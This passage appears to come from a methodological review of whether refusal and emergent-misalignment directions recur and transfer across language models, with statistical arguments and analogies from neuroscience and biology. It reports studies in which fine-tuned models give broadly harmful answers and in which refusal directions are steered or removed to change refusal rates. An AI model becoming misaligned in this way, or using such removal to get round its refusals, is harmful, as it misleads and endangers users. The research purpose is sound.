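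Armstrong and colleagues measure this loss with a coverage score, the length of a direction after the shrinkage divided by its original length. The score requires no labels from the target model. The map fitted on ordinary questions had coverage of 0.88 for refusal and 0.58 for correctness on ARC. The map's training data included 600 ARC questions without candidate answers, but the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by an answer.

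For refusal, recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8. This gap overstates how well coverage predicts transfer, since the task prompts raise coverage and may also supply the target's direction. Among pairs that used the ordinary-question map, coverage was unrelated to recovery (rank correlation −0.05). Low coverage is still a useful warning that a failure may come from the map rather than from a difference between the models.

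*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. It took directions for behaviours such as self-correction from a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and used four of them to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at nine strengths. None produced an effect that grew steadily with strength. The paper concludes that such directions do not control behaviour when transferred between models. That conclusion is secure only if Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own directions control the same behaviours and the transfer procedure preserves directions the two models are known to share.

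### Equal effects from different directions

A transferred refusal direction could pass all these tests with a recovered fraction of 1 and still differ from the target model's native direction, because several directions may produce the same behaviour.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which compares 11 kinds of refusal, provides the clearest evidence for this. The cosines between their directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and unnecessary refusals of harmless ones) to 0.92 (hate speech and help with crimes). Yet steering Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.1-8B with any of these directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with nearly the same trade-off. If researchers estimated one model's direction from incomplete requests and another's from unnecessary refusals, the recovered fraction might be close to 1 while the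 cosine was close to 0.

However, the directions were not fully interchangeable. Those from most of the non-safety categories acted more gradually, and removing them from Gemma left refusal rates of about 30% to 50%. Removal is generally the more discriminating test, because a large enough push may cause refusal from many starting points, while removing a component changes behaviour only if the model depends on it. But removal can miss a direction that matters. Removing the safety direction had little effect in Llama, which the paper attributes to redundant paths to refusal.

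The directions also produced different styles of refusal. Directions derived from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it is not human when refusing, while safety directions led it to mention harm or illegality. Counting refusals alone would not reveal these differences.

Side effects can show whether two directions are the same when their main effects cannot. In Murphy and Brostow's experiments with single-word directions, a rotation mapped vectors from the middle layers of one model to those of another. With the rotated vectors, the intended word ranked first among about 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the target model's own vectors. But the side effects of the two sets of vectors on other words had a correlation of only 0.78. For refusal, researchers could compare which prompts change from compliance to refusal, how the model words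 its refusals, and how its answers on unrelated tasks change.

A further test is to split the transferred direction into parts parallel and perpendicular to the native direction, then steer with the perpendicular part alone at full strength. If the perpendicular part does no better than a random direction, the effect came from the parallel part. If it works almost as well as the native direction, the target model has more than one working direction, and equal effects are only weak evidence that the models use the same one.

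### Comparing subspaces

If several directions control a behaviour, it makes more sense to compare the subspaces they span. Wang, Miehling and colleagues define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that controls it reliably. Adding directions should improve control until that number is reached, after which control should level off. They count only coherent responses as successes, because nonsense would otherwise count as a successful suppression of refusal.

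By this definition, safety refusal was one-dimensional in both models tested. This means one direction is enough, but there may be others. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions, as well as cones of directions that control refusal.

A comparison of single directions can miss a match between subspaces. Suppose the target has two working directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the transferred direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its cosines with them are 0.6 and 0.8, so it matches neither exactly, but it lies entirely in the plane they span. For two k-dimensional subspaces, let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors spanning each one. A standard measure of overlap is

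‖UᵀV‖² / k,

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared cosines between the columns of U and those of V. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The overlap expected by chance rises with the number of directions, k. For random subspaces it averages k/d, where d is the number of dimensions, or roughly the effective dimension if activations vary much more along some directions than others. With five directions, the chance overlap is 0.14 for the 110-direction model, whose effective dimension is 36, and 0.58 at the token just before Qwen2.5-7B's answer, where the effective dimension is 8.6. An overlap of 0.6 would be strong evidence in the first case but almost none in the second.

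Larger subspaces also make the causal test harder. When Wang, Miehling and colleagues removed three or five directions from Qwen2.5-3B, its responses became less coherent, which lowered the measured control. A transferred subspace should therefore be compared with both the target's own subspace and random subspaces of the same size. If the transferred subspace overlaps the target's own more than chance predicts and has the same specific effect, but the individual directions do not align, the models share a refusal subspace rather than a refusal direction.

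## How many independent models does the evidence contain?

A study that finds the same direction in seven models may contain seven independent pieces of evidence or only one. If all seven models come from the same checkpoint, they may have inherited the direction from it, in which case the study provides little evidence about models trained elsewhere. Support for the population claim, that a direction exists or works in most models of a given kind, therefore depends on how the tested models are related.

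### What each kind of replication varies

The table ranks six ways of repeating a result, from the weakest evidence for universality to the strongest.

| What is new | What usually stays the same | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model | The direction does not depend on particular prompts |
| Fine-tunes of one checkpoint | Pretraining, coordinates, inherited directions | Different fine-tuning data have a similar effect on this checkpoint |
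| Training seeds | Architecture, data, developer | The direction is not an accident of initialisation |
| Sizes | Data, developer, training methods | The direction persists across scale within a family |
| Families | Much of the public text, common training methods | The direction does not depend on one developer |
| Training data | The general structure of language and the world | The direction does not depend on particular texts |

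The ranking is only a rule of thumb. A new family usually differs in seed, size, data and architecture, so a success there is more informative than a success with a new seed. But a failure is harder to explain, because any of these differences could be responsible. Researchers need the weaker kinds of replication to find out which difference caused the failure.

New data comes last because even separate developers train on much of the same public text. If a direction appeared in two models trained on text that didn't overlap, the most likely explanation would be that predicting language requires it. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to run this test on released models.

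### Emergent misalignment: several fine-tunes, one checkpoint

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. Later that year, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets acquired similar misalignment directions. A direction from one fine-tuned model could also suppress the misbehaviour of another. However, Soligo's models were all fine-tuned from one released checkpoint.

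Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured the agreement in three published models of this kind, which had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, respectively. All three are LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original ones unchanged, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The directions in which fine-tuning had shifted their activations agreed at 0.90 on an index of sharing. Random adapters of matching size agreed at only 0.11, so the match is clearly not due to chance. The random adapters were the right baseline because their agreement was well above the 0.014 expected for random directions.

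Results in the same paper suggest why the three should agree. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical responses under two descriptions of their writer, one as reckless and one as careful. The differences in activation defined a small "persona" subspace. When Nadaf removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size gave 27.5%.

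If fine-tuning mainly uses something the checkpoint already contains, three fine-tunes of that checkpoint are three measurements of one inherited structure. The evidence for this is incomplete, because removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model was being trained to show. Removing the subspace may have taken away the ability to play any bad character, rather than something specific to misalignment. Nadaf limits the conclusions to this one model, size and fine-tuning method.

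In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether such fine-tunes also share components. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice and examined its attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. For each of 368 heads, they copied the fine-tuned head's output into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations along the misalignment direction.

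Three heads were among the top five in all three fine-tunes. If each top five were drawn at random from 368 heads, the expected number shared by all three would be about 0.001. Some heads are more likely than others to rank highly, but the agreement is still striking. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
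|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. When one fine-tune received the outputs of another's shared heads, those outputs restored on average 59% to 119% of the effect that its own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

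These results extend the agreement from directions to components, but not to other models. The comparison matches components by position, such as the fifth head of the 22nd layer, and a position has the same meaning in two models only if they share a checkpoint. Pretraining with another seed could put the same function in a different head. All three runs also used the same optimiser seed, and the medical model wrote the responses used to define all three directions. Haseeb and Tahir say that their study doesn't establish recurrence across architectures or training seeds.

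*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* studies transfer in four small models from different families. It is more relevant to universality, but none of its successful transfers met the paper's own standard for specificity.

### How common is the behaviour itself?

A direction for emergent misalignment cannot be universal across models that never become misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds. They then scored the models on 240 prompts. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds. Three other models showed a significant effect with only one seed, and seven showed none.

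Even if the 12 models were independent, a consistent effect in two of them would give a 95% interval of about 2% to 48% for its prevalence. They are not independent, since one of the three inconsistent models is the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1. The results also depended heavily on the seed, because three of the five models that ever showed the effect would have changed category if Schreiber and Goldstein had run only one of the two seeds.

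Prevalence also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B never became misaligned after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data. A claim about the direction should therefore name the models and the kind of fine-tuning it covers, for example "models that become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice".

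*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that existing analyses provide only limited evidence for a stable internal signature. In one experiment, a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. Nadaf objects that the paper's evidence about internal signatures consists of cosines between successive checkpoints, reported without a null model. Nadaf adds that correcting for length removed an apparent immunity to renewed misalignment but did not remove the misalignment itself. Neither side has evidence from enough separately trained models to show how common the direction is.

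### Agreement between training runs

Models that differ only in their seeds provide the cleanest test of whether a direction is an accident of training. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia suite, giving it ten seeds at each of five sizes. McCann's nine copies of Pythia-70m, which differed mainly by a rotation, are good evidence that training runs agree on much of the activation space as a whole.

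The suites are less useful for safety-relevant directions. The largest PolyPythias models have only 410 million parameters, and none has had safety training, so researchers can use them to study a sentiment direction but not a trained refusal behaviour. All 50 runs also belong to one family, because they share a developer, a design and a training corpus.

There is more evidence about a different kind of seed, the one used to train a sparse autoencoder on a fixed language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features one-to-one between autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

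*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 each feature reappeared in. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2026) used a far smaller autoencoder to sort a model's reasoning steps into 15 categories, and retrained it with five seeds.

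| Study | Language model | Features in the autoencoder | Average share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | about 16,000 | about 75% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the models, training methods and matching rules differ. But Paulo and Belrose also found that, within a single language model, larger autoencoders shared a smaller proportion of their features.

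Every run used the same activations, so these figures show how much disagreement the method of finding features adds by itself, not how much language models agree. If only 30% of features reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same model, a match of 25% between two models could be close to the highest the method can produce. The difference in means avoids this problem because it uses no random seed, so the same prompts always give the same direction.

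An average can also hide two distinct groups of features. In GPT-2, many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The stable features accounted for most of the information the autoencoder preserved. The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they spanned a subspace that was largely the same across runs.

### Why 42 pairs are not 42 observations

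Studies of transfer usually report results for pairs of models, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. The seven models used to test MATCHA, for example, give 42 ordered pairs. If one of the seven is unusual, it affects 12 of those pairs, six as the source and six as the target.

Suppose the transfer score for a pair is an overall average plus one contribution from each of the two models and some noise specific to the pair, all with variance 1. If the 42 scores were independent, the variance of their mean would be 3/42, or about 0.07. But each model's contribution appears in 12 scores, so the true variance is

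4/7 + 1/42 ≈ 0.60.

The standard error is then almost three times as large as the simple calculation gives. Adding more pairs from the same seven models could reduce only the second term.

A single model can also dominate when researchers test only some of the pairs, as Llama-3.1-8B did in *Plato's Key*. An interval that accounts for shared models, like the one Armstrong and colleagues reported for refusal transfer, is therefore much more informative than one that treats pairs as independent.

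### What are twelve related models worth?

The models themselves may also be related. Suppose a study tests m models from each of k families, and the results of two models from the same family have a correlation of ρ. Then the n = km models carry about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 12 models in four families with ρ = 0.8, this is 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 4.6.

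Adding more models from the same families hardly helps. Ten models per family, 40 in total, would raise the effective number only to 4.9, and with these families it can never exceed 5 (k/ρ). Adding one model from a fifth, unrelated family would raise the effective number by 1. Biologists who compare related species face the same problem and correct for shared ancestry.

The value 0.8 is an assumption. Researchers can estimate ρ as the share of total variance that lies between families, but with only four families the estimate is very imprecise. It is safer to treat ρ as 1 and count families.

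Counting families requires deciding which models belong to the same one, and distillation makes this difficult. Venhoff and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, so it is related to both. They also found that such distillation probably gives a model new ways of reasoning rather than just teaching it when to use those it has. A study that tested this model alongside a DeepSeek model and a Llama model could not safely count three families. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work showing that misalignment can also pass from one model to another through distillation.

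Some researchers already account for relationships between models. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) compares 16 models that link images with text. It groups them into two broad lineages, CLIP and SigLIP (including the newer SigLIP 2), and states that the 16 are not an independent sample.

Training on similar web text can also make results from different families correlated. If models from different families had a correlation of 0.3 in the example above, the effective number would fall from 4.6 to about 2.3. Whether to include this correlation depends on the claim. Nearly all current language models learn from similar text, so for a claim about current models, the shared influence is part of what the researchers want to measure. It becomes a source of error if the claim covers future models trained on other data, and testing more current models cannot remove that error.

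### Turning universality into a prevalence

"Universal" has no natural threshold, but researchers can estimate prevalence, the share of a defined population of model families that would pass a defined test. If the true share is g and researchers draw n families independently, the probability that all of them pass is gⁿ. When all n pass, researchers can rule out, at the 95% level, any g for which gⁿ is below 0.05, so the lower bound on g is 0.05^(1/n).

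| Independent families tested, all passing | 95% lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |

If a study tests three families and finds the effect in all of them, the effect could still be absent from most families. To claim that the effect is present in at least 90% of families, a study needs to test 29 families without a failure, or 46 if one fails.

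Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal direction in all 13 of their chat models. If the models were independent, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of models with such a direction would be 79%. But the models come from five families and four developers, so the bound falls to 55% if we count families and 47% if we count developers. These figures apply only to the claim that the same recipe finds a working direction in different models. Three fine-tunes of one Qwen checkpoint share a misalignment direction, but they count as only one observation about checkpoints, so the bound there is 5%.

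The formula assumes a random sample, but researchers choose models that have public weights, fit on their hardware and work with existing software. They may also drop a model on which the method fails. Either practice can make the true prevalence lower than the bound. Choosing the families before running any tests and reporting every failure solves the problem of dropped models, but the sample is still biased toward models that are easy to test.

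Twenty-nine independent families may not exist. Fewer are enough if the claim covers only a small population, because the tested families then make up a large part of it. Suppose there are 20 families, researchers draw 15 at random, and all 15 show the effect. If three of the 20 lacked the effect, the chance of missing all three would be under 1%. If two lacked it, the chance of missing both would be just over 5%. The 95% lower bound on the share of families with the effect is therefore 18 of 20, or 90%, compared with 82% for an unlimited population. This result supports a claim about those 20 families but not about families developed later.

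### Averages and "every model passes"

Many papers test whether the average effect across models is above zero. The average can be significantly above zero even when transfer fails in most models. For example, if transfer works perfectly in six of 20 models and not at all in the other 14, the average effect is 0.3 (p ≈ 0.01).

*Valid Population Inference for Information-Based Imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2016) describes a more severe version of this problem in brain imaging. Researchers often decode what a person is seeing from brain activity and test whether the average accuracy across people is above chance. A person's true accuracy cannot be below chance, so the population average is above chance if even a few people have the effect. A significant result therefore doesn't show that the effect is typical.

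A conjunction test is stricter because it requires a significant result in every tested model, so the largest p-value must be below 0.05. Passing supports the claim that all the tested models have the effect, but not that other models do. The test is also easy to fail for lack of data. If each model's test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, seven models that all have it will all pass only 21% of the time.

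Allefeld and colleagues' solution, prevalence inference, uses the lowest score among the tested individuals. Applied to models, it asks how often a model without the effect would score at least that high, which researchers can estimate by shuffling labels. If this probability is q, the lower bound on prevalence becomes

(0.05^(1/n) − q) / (1 − q).

When q is zero, this reduces to the simple formula. With seven families, the bound is 65% for q = 0, 63% for q = 0.05 and 50% for q = 0.3. A weak result in one family therefore lowers the bound even if that family narrowly passes. The method needs a suitable null for each model, so the choice of null described earlier, such as random directions or unrelated concepts, also affects the prevalence estimate.

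If some families clearly fail, researchers can still give a lower bound on the share of families that would pass. When 17 of 20 pass, the exact 95% lower bound is 66%. This figure is more useful than a claim of universality to a developer deciding whether to check a probe on a new model.

### Resampling models as well as prompts

Most confidence intervals in this literature come from resampling prompts. Haseeb and Tahir resampled their nine test prompts, and Nadaf treated clusters of related prompts as the unit of analysis. These intervals describe how the result might change with new prompts on the same models, but not with new models.

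Suppose average transfer scores differ between families with a standard deviation of 0.2, and between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each combination of family and prompt also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With seven families and 200 prompts, the variance of the overall mean is

0.2²/7 + 0.3²/200 + 0.5²/1,400 ≈ 0.0063,

which gives a standard error of 0.08. Resampling only the prompts leaves out the first term and gives 0.025, less than a third of the correct value. Even an unlimited number of prompts would leave a standard error of 0.076.

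Schütt and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this problem in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, where the two factors are people and the images they see. The obvious approach is to draw new samples of both factors at once, but this counts the noise three times. They therefore estimate the variance in three ways, by resampling only the first factor (V₁), only the second (V₂) and both together (V₁₂), and combine the results:

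variance = 2(V₁ + V₂) − V₁₂.

In the example, V₁ contains the family term plus the noise term, V₂ contains the prompt term plus the noise term, and V₁₂ contains the family and prompt terms plus three times the noise term. In the combination, the family, prompt and noise terms each appear once.

To apply this to language models, researchers should resample whole families, so that related models enter or leave together. If the scores compare pairs of models, researchers should also drop any pair in which resampling has matched a model with itself, because the two would be perfectly similar. The method cannot make up for a very small number of families. With four families, there are only 35 distinct resamples, and the estimate of the variance that comes from families is on average a quarter too small.

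### How often do dimensions recur in 162 vision models?

In the broadest study of recurrence, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 162 image models on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they calculated how similarly it represents each pair of photographs, then broke the resulting table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension assigns every photograph a weight of zero or more, and might give high weights to animals or to red objects. Because the weights refer to photographs rather than to a model's coordinates, dimensions from different models can be compared without an alignment map.

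Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions one-to-one for all 26,082 ordered pairs of models and scored each match by its squared cosine, calibrated against shuffled photographs. A dimension's universality is its average score across the other 161 models. Among the 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The ceiling, which they estimated by repeating the breakdown on the same model, had a median of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of that median. They note that a ceiling based on retrained models would probably be lower.

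Universality in this sense is an average across models, so a score of 0.5 could mean a moderate match in every model or a perfect match in half of them and none in the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues' count of how many autoencoders contain a feature distinguishes these cases, but the count depends on their threshold for a match.

Mahner and colleagues ranked the models by the average universality of their dimensions. To check whether the ranking depended on the choice of models, they recalculated it from random subsets of 32 models and found a median correlation of 0.97 with the original. When they scored each model only against models from other families, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. Both checks show that the ranking is stable, but not that the scores would stay the same.

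"Family" here means one of four classes of architecture, with 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, nine MLP-Mixers and three hybrids. Leaving out the other transformers still leaves many convolutional networks trained on the same images. At least 64 of the models learned to classify the same dataset, ImageNet-1K, and another 25 share both an architecture and a training set. Leaving out all models with the same training data would be a stricter check.

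Other comparisons in the study suggest that the choice of training data matters little as long as the images are diverse. Seven models with the same design but trained on different web datasets had more similar universality scores than seven models drawn at random. In a separate group of four models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on diverse objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

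Mahner and colleagues also tested untrained versions of the 79 distinct architectures. The untrained networks' dimensions scored only 0.047 against the trained models, close to the 0.030 for random noise. But they scored 0.223 against each other, slightly more than the trained models' average of 0.196. Agreement across dozens of architectures can therefore arise without learning, from the images and the general design of the networks, so counting models isn't enough to identify the source of their agreement.

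## What has neuroscience learned from comparing species?

Neuroscientists who compare species face the same problem as researchers who compare language models, usually with worse data. No neuron in a monkey's brain is known to correspond to a particular neuron in a person's. Many studies include fewer than ten animals, and the recordings are noisy and cover only a tiny part of each brain. Over several decades, neuroscientists have learned which comparisons are informative, partly by drawing conclusions that others later disputed.

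### The same photographs in monkeys and people

RSA grew out of psychology. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people how similar the shapes of US states were, and got much the same pattern of answers whether people saw the outlines or only the names. Shimon Edelman and colleagues applied similarity analysis to brain scans in 1998, and Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell used it to compare artificial neural networks in 2000. In the best-known use of RSA, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues did not try to match neurons between humans and monkeys. They point out that a one-to-one match cannot exist even between two people, who have different numbers of neurons.

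Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same 92 photographs of isolated objects to two monkeys and four people. In the monkeys, they recorded 674 neurons, one at a time, in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In the people, they used fMRI to measure activity in 316 small volumes of the same region. For each species, they computed how dissimilar the responses were for each of the 4,186 pairs of photographs. The monkey and human dissimilarities correlated at 0.49 (p < 0.0001 in a test with 10,000 shuffles of the photographs). In both species, responses to animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, with faces and bodies forming groups within the animate cluster.

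The overall correlation of 0.49 is not enough on its own to show that two regions have the same function. In the same study, human early visual cortex and human IT, which have different functions, correlated at 0.38, though some of this may be noise that they shared because the same scans measured both. The clusters are better evidence. In human IT, pairs of photographs that crossed the animate–inanimate boundary were 36 percentile points more dissimilar than pairs that did not, compared with only about 5 points in early visual cortex.

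Despite the overall match, the two species may also differ in how they represent human faces. Among the 12 human faces, the correlation between monkeys and people was −0.05, and human IT separated the faces more strongly than monkey IT did (p = 0.009). Twelve images provide little statistical power, but two language models could similarly agree on most prompts and differ on the few that matter for safety.

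### How much do individuals of one species agree?

Whether 0.49 is high depends on how well two people's tables, or two monkeys', correlate. If the correlation between people is 0.5, monkeys resemble people about as much as people resemble one another, but if it is 0.9, the species differ considerably. Kriegeskorte and colleagues combined both monkeys' neurons into one table and averaged the people's tables, and their article does not report the agreement between individuals.

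Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) included a benchmark of this kind in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*. They trained three monkeys to move a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of eight targets, while implants recorded activity in their motor cortex. They reduced each session's activity to its ten leading principal components and used CCA to align every pair of sessions from different monkeys. Their score was the average of the four highest correlations.

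CCA searches for the best-matching combinations, so it finds some correlation even in unrelated data. Safaie and colleagues measured this lower limit by aligning randomly chosen stretches of recording with the targets shuffled, and separately by aligning artificial data that had the same covariances as the real recordings. For the upper limit, they aligned two random sets of trials from a single session and took the 99th percentile over 1,000 repetitions. The agreement between monkeys was far above the lower limit and nearly as high as the upper one. Procrustes alignment, which is less flexible than CCA, gave similar results, so the match did not depend on CCA's extra flexibility.

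They also trained a decoder to predict hand movements from one monkey's aligned activity and tested it on another monkey. It was almost as accurate as a decoder trained and tested on the same animal, and using separate trials for alignment, training and testing made little difference. However, the 126 comparisons in these results come from only three pairs of monkeys, and the reported p-values, some as small as 10⁻²², were calculated as if the comparisons were independent.

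Neural activity was less similar among four mice that pulled a joystick, and their movements were also less consistent. Two monkeys doing the same task had more similar neural activity than one monkey doing two related tasks. Researchers should therefore match behaviour before comparing what produces it. If two language models refuse different requests, for example, a mismatch between their refusal directions may reflect only that difference in behaviour.

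Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar neural activity. Safaie and colleagues trained artificial networks on the monkeys' task and penalised some of them for resembling earlier ones. The penalised networks produced nearly the same movements with different internal dynamics. They conclude that the similarity in the monkeys' activity reflects constraints on brain circuits that members of a species share. They found similar activity among monkeys and among mice, but didn't align activity between the two species.

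*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared monkeys' visual cortex with artificial networks, using agreement within each group as a baseline for agreement between them. It trained decoders to classify images from the activity of each brain or network, then correlated the decoders' scores image by image, which compares single directions rather than whole spaces. The scores correlated about as strongly between networks as between monkeys, but less strongly between networks and monkeys.

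Even within a species, some dimensions are more widely shared than others. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) analysed fMRI scans of eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs several times. For each person, they found the response dimensions that were reproducible across repeated viewings, then measured how much of each they could recover from another person's brain responses. On a scale where 1 is complete recovery, the result was 0.959 for the most reproducible dimension and 0.868 for a weighted average of the first ten. A benchmark for a refusal direction should therefore come from comparing refusal directions across models, not from the models' average similarity.

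For language models, the closest equivalent to individuals of one species is a set of training runs that differ only in their random seeds. Suppose the refusal directions of two developers' models have a cosine of 0.55 after mapping. The choice of developer hardly matters if the directions from each developer's own runs have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, but the developers' models differ substantially if that cosine is 0.95. Splitting the prompts in half cannot replace comparing runs, because it measures only how reproducible the direction is within one run.

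### A drug that changes the response in both species

In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and Liu (2025) compared activity in people and mice and also intervened in both species. They puffed air at the subjects' eyes. Both species blinked almost immediately, then kept their eyes partly closed for longer, and the people described the puffs as unpleasant. Ketamine, a drug that blunts emotion, reduced the longer closure but left the initial blink intact. This behavioural test involved four people and five mice.

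Kauvar and colleagues then recorded brain activity in seven patients who already had electrodes implanted for epilepsy, and used probes to record single neurons in mice. They estimated a direction for the lasting response in each subject. The weight of each electrode or neuron was its average activity after the puff minus its average before, divided by a measure of its variability. This is a difference in means with each coordinate rescaled. Under ketamine, activity along this direction fell in both species and recovered afterwards. Activity along a second direction, estimated from the first tenth of a second after the puff, did not change significantly.

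In the terms used for language models, this supports the recipe claim, because the same procedure found a direction with similar properties in every subject analysed. It also shows that one intervention has the same selective effect in both species. But Kauvar and colleagues did not test whether the human and mouse directions correspond, because they fitted no alignment map between the two species.

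The intervention was also much less precise than steering. Ketamine acts on the whole brain, so the lasting activity and the eye closure may both have changed for some other reason. In mice, ketamine also shortened the lasting response to an emotionally neutral tone, so a response's sensitivity to ketamine does not show that it is emotional. Kauvar and colleagues interpret the neutral-tone result as a general loss of persistent activity, with blunted emotion as one consequence. Controls in people ruled out some simpler explanations, since neither spontaneous blinks nor the sound of the puff alone produced the same brain-wide response.

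Two choices limit what the human data can show. Kauvar and colleagues started with 14 eligible patients and kept only the seven whose longer eye closure shrank under ketamine and later recovered. Other medication may explain some of the exclusions, but because the remaining patients were chosen for responding as expected, the result can't show how common the effect is. The researchers also examined seven frequency bands in the human recordings and chose the one whose time course most resembled the time course in mice. Like choosing the best match from a search over layers, this makes the two species look more alike. Ketamine also had a significant effect in a second band, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on that choice.

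### Inherited or evolved twice?

Stanford University (2025) announced that humans and mice share these features of brain activity and that, "by extension", so do all the mammals in between. Whether a similarity between two species supports this conclusion depends on why they are alike. Biologists call a similarity homologous if the species inherited it from a common ancestor, and analogous if it evolved independently. A bat's wing and a human arm are homologous as forelimbs, whereas the wings of bats and insects are analogous.

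Details that a function does not require can help show whether two species inherited a similar trait from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Human and octopus eyes both have a lens and a retina, but the nerve fibres run in front of the light receptors in humans and behind them in octopuses. The eyes work in similar ways because they solve the same problem, not because a common ancestor had such an eye.

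The two kinds of similarity support different predictions. An inherited feature is likely to occur in other descendants of the same ancestor, while one that evolved several times is likely to occur wherever the same problem arises, even in an unrelated lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and mice also gave rise to the other primates, the other rodents and rabbits, but the ancestors of dogs, elephants and kangaroos had already branched off. So even if humans and mice inherited their response from that ancestor, that would not show that dogs have it. With only two species, Kauvar and colleagues cannot rule out that the response evolved separately in each.

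Fine-tunes of one checkpoint are like closely related species. The misalignment direction that three Qwen fine-tunes share is probably inherited from their checkpoint, so further fine-tunes of that checkpoint should have it too. A direction that reappears in models trained from scratch on different data would resemble convergent evolution, and would be much better evidence about future models.

Shared descent can also create false correlations. Joseph Felsenstein's *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) introduced a correction that biologists still use. Suppose A and B are sister species, as are C and D, and that two traits have the values (9, 8) in A, (7, 10) in B, (3, 2) in C and (1, 4) in D. Across the four species, the traits correlate at 0.8. Felsenstein's method replaces the species with differences that evolved independently:

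1. Subtract B from A and D from C. Both differences are (2, −2).
2. Estimate the ancestor of each pair by averaging, which gives (8, 9) and (2, 3), and subtract one ancestor from the other. The difference is (6, 6).
3. Divide each difference by the square root of the evolutionary time between the two species or ancestors, because lineages drift further apart over time. If this is 2 units for the sisters and 18 for the ancestors (including an allowance for uncertainty about the ancestors' values), the three results are about (1.4, −1.4), (1.4, −1.4) and (1.4, 1.4).

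The correlation between these contrasts, computed without subtracting their means, is −0.33. The original correlation of 0.8 came almost entirely from one split between two ancestors. Researchers could make the same mistake by concluding that larger models share a direction more strongly when all their large models came from one family.

A family tree of n species yields n − 1 contrasts. All three studies included just two species, so each had only one contrast, which no correction can make up for.

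### What a few neurons can show

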